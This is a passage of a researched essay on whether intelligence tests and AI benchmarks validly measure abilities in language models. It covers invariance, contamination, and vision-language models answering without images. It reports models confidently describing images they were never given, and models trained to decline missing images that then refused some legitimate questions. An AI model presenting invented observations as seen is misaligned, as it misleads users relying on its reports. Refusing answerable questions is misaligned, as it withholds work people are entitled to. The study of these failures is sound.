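In *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (2017), the psychologist Jelte Wicherts tested the method by comparing groups on Raven puzzles, then replacing one group's puzzles with 60 questions about personality or about anxiety and anger. The method still indicated that the groups differed in *g*. He adds in *This (method) is (not) fine* that correcting for sampling error and unreliable measures cannot repair it. His objection concerns single questions, so it applies directly to the South African result but less to the 64 studies, which compared whole tests.

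Even with whole tests, a negative correlation between *g* loadings and score gains does not prove that *g* stayed the same. Suppose practice raises *g* by 0.2 standard deviations. This adds 0.16 to the score on a test with a loading of 0.8 and 0.08 on a test with a loading of 0.4. If practice also teaches test-specific tricks worth 0.10 on the first test and 0.40 on the second, the gains are 0.26 and 0.48. The test with the lower loading shows the larger gain, although *g* has risen. The safer conclusion is that most of the improvement is specific to the tests.

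*Adaptive n-back training does not improve fluid intelligence at the construct level*, by Colom, Román and colleagues, provides similar evidence from memory training. Participants practiced the N-back task, which became harder as they improved. The training raised scores on some individual tests, but not fluid intelligence as estimated from several tests together. The researchers suggest that it may have improved visual and spatial processing. Someone who had looked at only one of the tests could have mistaken this for a rise in intelligence.

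The evidence that a human test measures ability comes mostly from people who have not rehearsed it. Intensive coaching weakens the link between the score and *g*, even for the people psychologists designed the test for. Developers can train a model on far more exam questions than any student could attempt, so part of its improvement on exams may resemble the gain a person gets from practice.

### How AI benchmarks measure up

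*Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Reynolds cites, shows how often benchmark developers look for this kind of evidence. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, language-model screening to 522, and a final human check to 445. Benchmarks with images were eligible. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each benchmark's developers defined what they were measuring, chose questions, scored answers and defended their conclusions.

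About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61% treated what they measured as a combination of several parts, which makes a single overall score harder to interpret. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38% drew on human exams or other existing material. Only 16% of the papers reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

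Fifty-three percent of the papers offered some justification that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. This count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. About 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, which is the minimum that convergent evidence requires, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

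*Measuring what Matters* also gives an example of an exam that can mislead when language models take it instead of students. AIME is an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score would therefore not show whether a language model can handle large numbers, which have been a weak point for these models. This limitation doesn't matter for students, because nobody uses AIME to test their arithmetic.

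The review records only what papers report, so a poorly documented benchmark may still measure the right ability. Coding the papers also involved judgment, and two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The percentages are therefore uncertain, although errors of a few points would not change the general picture. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

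Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity directly by running 53 models on 56 text-only benchmarks. Seventeen were meant to measure abilities, which the researchers grouped as reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 concerned safety, including social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers computed how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

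They first removed eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were bunched near the top and four because the scores depended too much on answer format. The instructions for bAbI, one of the latter four, require a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions is a route with two directions, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not get these right, and 47 of the 53 models failed all 52.

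On the remaining 48 benchmarks, the convergent evidence for abilities was good. Benchmarks with the same ability label ranked the models in broadly similar ways, while many safety benchmarks with the same label agreed weakly or even disagreed. The discriminant evidence was poor, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Of the four abilities, only summarization was distinct from the others.

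The researchers confirmed this by holding back a fifth of the individual answers and predicting which ones would be correct, using either a single ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Separate scores helped much more, by 0.062, when one benchmark measured refusal of harmful requests and the other measured needless refusal of harmless ones, which shows that the method can detect a real difference when there is one.

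Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to pick which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

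Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did. But nearly all the refusal benchmarks used a second language model to grade the answers, and the reasoning benchmarks did not, so the effect of grading method is hard to separate from the difference between refusal and reasoning. Campbell and Fiske's design avoids this problem by testing every ability in every format, but existing benchmarks rarely allow that.

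Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and got similar results. However, they did not remove the effect of any general ability that raises scores on all the benchmarks. Their models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest probably do better than the smallest on almost everything. This difference would make reasoning and knowledge scores correlate even if the benchmarks measured two distinct abilities.

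Because of the overlap, a high score on one of these benchmarks could equally reflect knowledge, which makes it weaker evidence of reasoning in particular. The overlap does much less to undermine the claim that the benchmarks measure something general, because a general factor would also make scores on different abilities rise and fall together.

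## Whether tests made for people mean the same for models

A test that measures reasoning well in people may measure something else in a language model. Psychologists face a similar problem when they develop a test with one group and give it to another. For example, people who take a reasoning test in their second language may score lower than native speakers who reason equally well, because the test partly measures their command of the language.

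### Measurement invariance

Scores from two groups have the same meaning only if the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. William Meredith gave it a precise definition in 1993:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Once a tester knows someone's ability, also knowing their group should not change their predicted score. If native speakers at a certain level of reasoning have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and second-language speakers at the same level have a 50% chance, the question fails this condition.

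Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, an updated version of the paper that likens testing a model to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, apply this condition to AI. They write the score on a single question as:

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

This is Spearman's equation with an intercept added and the remainder called noise. The intercept is the expected score at the zero point of the ability scale, which is usually the average ability. The score no longer has to be in standard deviations, so a loading can be larger than 1. To check for invariance, researchers estimate the intercept and loading separately for each group and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain. If only the intercepts differ, as they might for second-language speakers, scores can still be compared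 within each group but not between groups.

Different loadings cause a more serious problem. Suppose that a person and a model both score 80% on an exam, and that two abilities affect the result: reasoning, and recall of similar questions. On both scales, 0 is the human average. People mostly reason their way to the answers, while models mostly recall them:

person's score = 60 + 16 × reasoning + 4 × recall

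model's score = 60 + 4 × reasoning + 16 × recall

The person is at 1 on both reasoning and recall, which gives 60 + 16 + 4 = 80. The model is at −1 on reasoning and 1.5 on recall, which gives 60 − 4 + 24 = 80. A tester who applied the human equation to both would probably conclude that the model reasons better than the average person, when it reasons worse. A new exam where recall doesn't help and each score is 60 + 16 × reasoning would reveal the mistake, because the person would get 76 and the model 44.

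### Generations of people

Invariance can fail even between generations in the same country. During the twentieth century, scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. If the tests were invariant over time, psychologists could attribute the rise to the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked whether the tests measure the same thing in different generations. They used five sets of data, including Dutch results on a standard adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999. They found invariance between the generations "untenable" because, on some subtests, people with the same underlying ability got different scores depending on their generation. Part of the rise in scores could still be a real gain in ability, but the scores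 alone do not show how much.

Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, looked for a psychological explanation of rising scores. They compared two generations at the same age, 20 years apart, on tests where people had to find the next item in a series. In the series *aybycydy*, the repeated *y* makes it easy to see that the other letters follow the alphabet, so the next letter is *e*. The series *abbacddceff* is more abstract. It is made of four-letter groups, such as *abba* and *cddc*, with new letters in each group. The next letter is again *e*, but the solver has to notice that *a*, *c* and *e* play the same role. The later generation did better on such abstract relations than people of the same overall ability in the earlier one. The same total score therefore reflected a somewhat different mix of skills.

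The correlations between tests can change too. In Austria, average IQ scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the positive correlations between tests (the "positive manifold") weakened, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024). However, the 2018 sample was also more educated, with about 58% in the top two education levels, compared with 34% in 2005.

A language model differs from any person far more than people differ from their grandparents, so researchers can't assume invariance between people and models. But these cases also show that a test can still be useful without invariance, since psychologists still use intelligence tests to compare people of the same generation.

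### The case against using human tests

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait without first validating the test on models. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 a 60-question personality questionnaire 100 times. One question, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the question had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which therefore explained 36% of the variation in answers, and low loadings on the other four traits in the questionnaire. In GPT-4, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation, and the loading on neuroticism was almost the same (0.24). The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 questions from the analysis because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

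This shows that the question does not work for repeated runs of GPT-4 as it does for people, but the comparison is odd because the human figures describe differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures describe random variation in one model's answers. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes in their answers might not follow the five traits either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. They report also finding no invariance when they varied the answers in other ways, such as telling the model to play different characters.

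The personality result does not apply directly to intelligence. People and models describe themselves on a personality questionnaire, and a model can call itself inventive without being so. Reasoning questions have correct answers, so a model that gets one right has at least done the task it was given. The loadings still need to be checked for intelligence tests, which the researchers did not do.

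An exam score may mean different things even for two models, if their developers trained them on different material. MMLU, a large text-only benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. On these two subjects alone, a model that gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry scores 84% overall, while one that gets 80% in law and 90% in chemistry scores 81%. Extra training on legal questions could put the first model ahead, but few people would say that it had become more intelligent.

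Similar average scores are also weak evidence that models and people share a trait. On the personality questionnaire, human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose half the questions use reversed wording, so that agreement counts against the trait. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything scores 4 on the normally worded half and 2 on the reversed half. Its average is 3, which is within the human range even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

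In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts, but they did not match the behaviour. To test for racism, for example, the researchers asked each model to recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving to a new city. Models with higher racism scores tended to make less biased recommendations. Attitudes are different from intelligence, and developers often train models to give acceptable answers to sensitive questions. Even so, the study shows that test scores can correlate with one another as expected without predicting behaviour.

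### A flawed test of the CHC model

Reddy (2025) goes further in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claiming that the CHC model, which M3GIA also uses, is fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy gave models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 questions on four CHC abilities and marked the answers in two ways. A program gave credit only for exact matches with the expected answer, and a second language model judged whether each answer contained the right idea.

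On the 50 questions about acquired knowledge, all eight models in the results scored 100% by exact match but only 25% to 62% when graded by the judge. Reddy calculates that the chance of eight perfect scores is about 1 in 10¹²⁰ and concludes that the human framework does not apply to models. But the calculation assumes that each answer has a 50% chance of being right, so it rules out only random guessing. The models would also get perfect scores if they knew all the answers or if the marking program was faulty.

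A marking fault seems the most likely explanation. In Reddy's example, a model correctly named the capital of France in a full sentence but got no credit, because the expected answer was the single word "Paris". With marking that strict, eight perfect scores are hard to believe. The judge's printed instructions also give a full mark for an incorrect answer. This is probably a misprint, since the lowest mark they allow is 0.5, yet GPT-5 averaged 0.48.

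Even without these problems, the study could not show that the CHC model is unsuitable. It compares two ways of marking the same answers, and a disagreement between them is a reason to improve the marking. On fluid reasoning, where the exact-match scores look more plausible, the two methods agreed fairly well (correlation 0.69). To test invariance, a study would have to give people and models the same questions and compare the loadings, which Reddy does not do.

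### IQ tests for machines

The debate about giving human tests to machines is older than language models. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines, written by Pritika Sanghi as an undergraduate project, that scored close to the human average on IQ tests. The program looked for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applied a fixed rule. For a number series, it checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, were each multiplied by a constant factor to give the next, or followed another common pattern. For some word puzzles, it searched a list of about 25,000 words for letters that would end one word and begin another, as "se" does in "wise" and "sent".

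The program averaged 96.27 on 12 IQ tests, compared with a human average of about 100. People had to reformat most of the questions before entering them. The program could not attempt several common types of question, including those with pictures, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing on these. Its results ranged from 59 to 112.5. It averaged about 106 on eight tests from a single series and about 78 on the other four. It did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and logic and badly on those that required general knowledge and language. A person's scores on different IQ tests would normally be much closer together, so the average does not show how unusual the program's results were.

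The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter trial in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He offered to have the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* and other experts develop a set of intelligence tests for Watson that would yield a real IQ score. Programmers would know the types of test in advance at the first level of the challenge but not at the second, and only a computer that passed the second level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

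Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, agreed with Detterman that IQ tests are better than chess or quiz shows for assessing machines, but pointed out that a student's program had already passed some of them. Test organisers could always choose questions that current machines fail, but they would have to replace the questions each time the technology improved. Websites do this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. Such questions can separate people from machines for a while without measuring intelligence.

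Their more general objection is that there is no agreed population of machines to test. Psychologists calculate a question's difficulty and its loading on *g* from the answers of many people, but an engineer could build a machine that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. Nor can the loadings found in people be applied to machines. Completing a series has a high loading on *g* in people, yet a simple program can do it. Reading distorted letters probably has a very low loading, but it was hard for machines at the time.

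Dowe and Hernández-Orallo preferred tests whose difficulty is defined mathematically. Hernández-Orallo had helped design one in 1998, in which the difficulty of a series was roughly the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Difficulty defined this way does not have to be measured on a population of test-takers, but narrow programs can still do well. Sanghi's program also did slightly better than people on this test.

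Sanghi's program shows that a system can get an average IQ score without general intelligence, but it is a poor model of current AI. Sanghi wrote rules for particular types of question, and people adapted the questions to fit those rules. A multimodal language model can take the questions as printed, including the pictures, and can also do many other tasks, so its success needs a different explanation.

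The objection about population still applies. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, but developers built many of them from the same few originals. As Sühr and colleagues note, researchers have not agreed which models would make up a representative sample, or even whether to treat a model as an individual or a population. Until they agree, they can estimate loadings for a particular set of models, but not for models in general.

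### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The claim came from a study led by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later argued that the comparison group may have consisted of people who had already failed the exam at least once, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* The same number of correct answers would rank lower among first-time candidates.

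This criticism concerns the human comparison group, not the number of correct answers. Martínez's finding about essays bears more directly on what the score means. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he says that GPT-4 did particularly badly on essays compared with practising lawyers, and that essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work. A lawyer and GPT-4 with the same total would therefore have reached it in different ways, like the person and the model who both scored 80%. This only hints at a failure of invariance, because people's essay and multiple-choice scores also differ, and a proper check would need the full pattern of answers. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and later models may write much better essays.

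The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to judging language models by professional exams at all. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), they point out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exams test subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, more than practical skill, which is hard to assess in a standard format. This weakness matters less for human candidates, who usually have to develop some skill in legal reasoning to pass, than for a model trained on a vast amount of text, which may need much less of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather test models on tasks that professionals do, and study how professionals work with AI.

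### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It raises the intercept in the equation for a single question, since a model that remembers the answer scores higher than an equally able one that has never seen the question. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of an exam and can solve half of the remaining questions, it will score 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 65%, but it would score 50% on an entirely new exam.

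Narayanan and Kapoor report that the researcher Horace He tested GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on easy problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before September 5 and failed all those from after September 12. Given only the title of an old problem, it could produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

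Exams rarely allow such a clean comparison by date, so developers search the training data for overlaps instead. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and looked for exact matches. AI Snake Oil notes that this method misses a question if the copy in the training data has different names and numbers. For the bar exam, however, OpenAI seems to have used a newly written version, so memorised questions probably don't explain that result, though the training data doubtless included many similar ones.

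Later evidence suggests that the problem continued after GPT-4. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) cites a 2024 review of 30 prominent language models, which found that the developers of only nine had reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests. The paper also describes GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills in new numbers. Models' scores varied noticeably when only the numbers changed. When the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but was not, accuracy fell by up to 65%. Memorisation would produce the first result, but the second could equally come from poor reasoning, since a distracting clause can mislead a solver who has never seen the problem.

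Roig's own benchmark, built by the company Kamiwaza AI, generates new values for every question so that no model is given the same test twice. On its office tasks, such as extracting figures from a database, newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones, although they usually do on traditional benchmarks. Contamination might explain the difference, but so might the tasks, which require models to use software tools over several steps. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how much contamination adds to current scores.

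### Preparation and fair comparison

Students also prepare for exams by working through past papers and learning standard answers. If such practice disqualified a score, it would disqualify most human exam results. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe memorisation as a matter of degree.

Preparation alone doesn't make a score worthless. Human norms come from people who have prepared to a typical extent, so the usual interpretation of a score already allows for some practice. But that interpretation becomes unreliable for a group that has prepared far more than those people, as intensively coached students and language models have.

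Sühr and colleagues suggest giving every model the same additional training on the type of task in the test before comparing them, which would be impractical with people. If one model was ahead only because it had more training on such tasks, its lead should shrink.

A shared test also lets researchers compare the performance of models and people directly, whatever the test measures. If a model answers more exam questions correctly than a group of college students, it is better at answering those questions, and this may be all that someone choosing a study aid needs to know. Sühr and colleagues agree that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights, and that benchmarks have driven progress by letting researchers rank competing methods.

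Critics object to extending the comparison between people and models beyond the test. Models tend to keep their ranking on new tests only if they have learned from the same data, which people and language models have not. A model that beats students on an exam may therefore do worse than them on practical work in the same subject, even if the students with the best exam results are also the best at that work.

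## Right answers to visual questions without the image

A model that beats students on a visual exam may not have needed the images. Researchers check this with a blind test, giving the model the same questions without the images. If it still scores well above the guessing rate, it is using a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without the ability the question is supposed to test.

### How text gives the answer away

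Some visual questions can be answered from their wording alone. If a question about a photograph asks what the man with the tennis racket is about to hit, the answer is almost certainly a ball. Other questions need only world knowledge, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*. Implausible wrong options can also reveal the answer. If a geometry question asks for an angle in an acute triangle and three of the four options are above 90 degrees, a solver can choose the fourth without looking at the diagram.

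The way researchers build a dataset can also create patterns that are visible only across many questions. If the right answer to "Is there a fracture?" is yes for 80% of the X-rays in a test, a model that always answers yes scores 80%. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) points out that an ordinary blind test can miss such patterns because the model has had no chance to learn them. It proposes training a program on the text and answers of most of the questions, then checking how many of the remaining answers the program can predict. These patterns are much stronger in some benchmarks than in others.

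*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to 2017, when Goyal and colleagues found that models trained on VQA, a large set of questions about photographs, could answer correctly from the question alone. That finding led to a more balanced version of the dataset, in which guessing yes or no succeeded less often. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues made the usual answers to questions differ between training and test, which showed how heavily the models relied on language.

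Later benchmark builders, including those behind MMMU-Pro and MMStar, discarded questions that language models could answer without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) checked the result on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions, by running three small models with and without the images. On 20.2% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was the same both times. But ties also happen by luck, and when the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions, 17.0% still tied. On more than half of the questions that tied before shuffling, all three models were wrong both with and without the image. For these models, at least, the filter seems to have removed most of the shortcuts.

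### The Mirage study

Stronger models may find shortcuts that weaker ones miss. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images without any sign of doubt, on average more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas licence plate. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

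In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) attribute mirages to training on questions with matching images, which never teaches models what to do when the image is missing or wrong. They gave ten models extra training on blank and mismatched images, with a refusal as the correct response. The models then produced mirages for 3% to 18% of such images, down from 45% to 88%. However, they also refused some questions with the right image (up to 25% in one training run of one model). *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) found that a more structured prompt was enough for stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, to notice most missing or unrelated images, but many weaker models still failed.

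Mirages matter for benchmarks because the answers that come with them are often correct. Asadi and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro and two sets of questions about videos), and three were medical (VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscope images and MedXpertQA-MM on expert-level clinical cases). They defined the mirage score as a model's accuracy on a benchmark without images divided by its accuracy with them. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

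The instructions for the multiple-choice tests required the models to select exactly one answer, so a model that would normally ask for the missing picture had to answer anyway. The experiment is therefore a fair measure of how much the text reveals about the answers, but a poor guide to how often a model would answer as if it had seen the image in ordinary use.

Asadi and colleagues also compared two kinds of blind test, using GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks. In one, they left out the image without comment. In the other, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

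The researchers suggest that a model scores higher when it treats the image as present because it then uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when openly guessing. In support of this, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two of the benchmarks when the instructions named the benchmark. But this comparison covers only one model, and a model might also reason less carefully when asked to guess. Whatever the cause, benchmark builders who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image will probably miss some.

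The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On a private test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This result is very weak evidence of medical skill. The training and test questions came from the same collection, so any link between wording and answer in one set probably held in the other, and the radiologists are unlikely to have studied 100,000 such questions beforehand. The result does show that a model can score above expert level on this test without seeing the images.

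### Correcting for guessing

The mirage score has a flaw, because it counts lucky guesses as accuracy that the model has kept. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test with the images and 45% without them. The ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. But random guessing would score 25% in either case. The model is 35 points above chance with the images and 20 points above it without them, so it keeps only 20 ÷ 35, or 57%, of its gain over chance. In general:

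share of gain kept = (score without images − chance) ÷ (score with images − chance)

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) used this formula to audit a small Qwen model on several benchmarks. Without images, the model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice questions in MathVerse, which pairs mathematics problems with diagrams. The correction separates these two tests, which had looked about equally weak, by lowering the share to 27% for BLINK and 66% for MathVerse. It also lowers the share from 82% to 62% for multiple-choice questions in MMMU, and from 47% to about zero for MMStar.

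Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of their models answered correctly without images, so the same correction works on their data. The table assumes a chance score of 25% on MMMU-Pro, which they ran with four options, and 20% on MicroVQA, which they describe as having five.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Simple ratio | Share of gain over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
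| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The corrected shares are well below 70% to 80%, but they are still large for tests of vision. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on both benchmarks with the images and lowest without them, so it led the other two models only when it had the images. By these counts, it scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without the images and gained 36.7 points from them, which conflicts with one of the study's main claims, that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them.

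The correction can also understate a model's use of shortcuts, because a model that declines to answer a question asked without its image gets no credit, whereas a guesser would sometimes be right. In Degtiarev and colleagues' audit of MMStar, OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions asked without images.

Guessing also distorts B-Clean, the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, B-Clean removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of them. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five other models and 2,280 multiple-choice questions from several benchmarks, and it flagged 61%, fewer than the 70% they would expect from random guessing.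 It flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, excluding yes-or-no questions. Guessing rarely works on these, so that figure is better evidence of shortcuts.

The questions left after B-Clean are also a biased sample, because it keeps only those that the model got wrong without the image. If the model gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again, so the method itself causes some of the fall in its score. With images, GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right, which is below the guessing rate.

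### Taking away part of the image

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, both without the picture and with parts of it removed or changed. Their main test was POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. Guessing gets about half of such yes-or-no questions right, and most of the models scored exactly 50% without an image. On MME, another yes-or-no test, they scored between 50% and 56%. The models clearly needed some kind of picture for these two tests. On A-OKVQA, which also draws on general knowledge, they scored 38% to 51% without one. That is well above chance if the questions have four options, although the researchers describe all three results as near chance.

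However, the models needed surprisingly little of the picture. Image tokens are the vectors that carry the picture into the language model. When the researchers randomly deleted three quarters of them, two of the models lost only about 3 points on POPE, and the scores of two larger ones did not decline steadily.

This may be partly because the image encoder mixes information between patches before the deletion, so the remaining tokens can still carry traces of the missing ones. When the researchers instead blacked out three quarters of the photograph before the encoder processed it, accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points, from 94–98% to 76–81%. Only the part of the score above 50% depends on the picture, and the models lost roughly a third or more of that part. Lan and colleagues nevertheless consider the loss small for such heavy damage.

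Changing the object itself is more revealing. The researchers took photographs that contained the object in question and used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. The correct answer was now "no", but the models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, probably because they relied on the rest of the scene. A kitchen usually has an oven, so a model that recognises a kitchen can often answer correctly about the oven without finding it. A blind test would not detect this shortcut, because the model needs the image to recognise the kitchen.

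Lan and colleagues tested fairly small models, and larger ones may check more carefully. Their experiment still indicates that a high POPE score is good evidence that a model uses the photograph, but weaker evidence that it has found the object.

### Why the findings differ by benchmark

Some benchmarks are very easy to answer without the image, and others are almost impossible. In the audit behind MMGist, Yuan and colleagues gave only the text of their 23,250 benchmark questions to five of the smaller commercial and open models and sampled eight answers from each. The models scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, about twice the guessing rate. Yuan and colleagues removed 9,465 questions (40.7% of the total) because the models answered them correctly more than half the time on average, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions.

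Luck can explain only a small part of that. Suppose each of the five models picked one of four options at random and repeated it all eight times. A question would cross the threshold only if at least three models picked the right option, which would happen on about 10% of questions.

The differences depend mainly on how much the image contributes. Ahmed and colleagues compared five models with and without images on questions from ten benchmarks. On DocVQA, where the answer is usually printed on a scanned page, average accuracy rose from 12% to 89% with the image. General knowledge can't supply a detail such as the total on an invoice. On MedXpertQA-MM, where the text often describes the patient at length, the image added only about one point. It would probably add more for models with room to reason, because the researchers cut off most answers after 128 tokens. In the Stanford study, which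 allowed longer reasoning, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 44% to 66% with the image.

How much the image helps can also vary within a benchmark. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that one system's accuracy on accounting questions in MMMU rose from 36.7% without the image to 56.7% with it, because the numbers needed for the calculation are often only in the picture. In art, accuracy fell from 63.3% without the image to 56.7% with it. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 questions per subject, in which case the drop in art would be two questions.

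How well models do without the images also depends on how researchers write and mark the questions. Singla and colleagues took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had a language model write new questions about them, including one set written from the image alone. Without the images, six open models got 1% to 9% right. On the original questions, they scored 5% to 9% without the images and 40% to 69% with them. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the models probably had no list of options or often declined to answer. The result is a counterexample to the idea that visual benchmarks in general can be solved from text. However, the researchers tested only small open models without the images, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the answers to the questions written from the image alone.

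Newer and stronger models still answer many visual questions correctly without the image. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 1,116 scientific questions. The models got 35.5% right with the images and 21.0% without them, and their output mentioned a missing image in only 9.2% of the runs without images. The gap between the best and worst model was 38.6 points with the images and 18.5 without them. A good part of the difference between models on this benchmark therefore depends on the images, though all the models also benefit from the text.

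### Whether inference from text is itself intelligent

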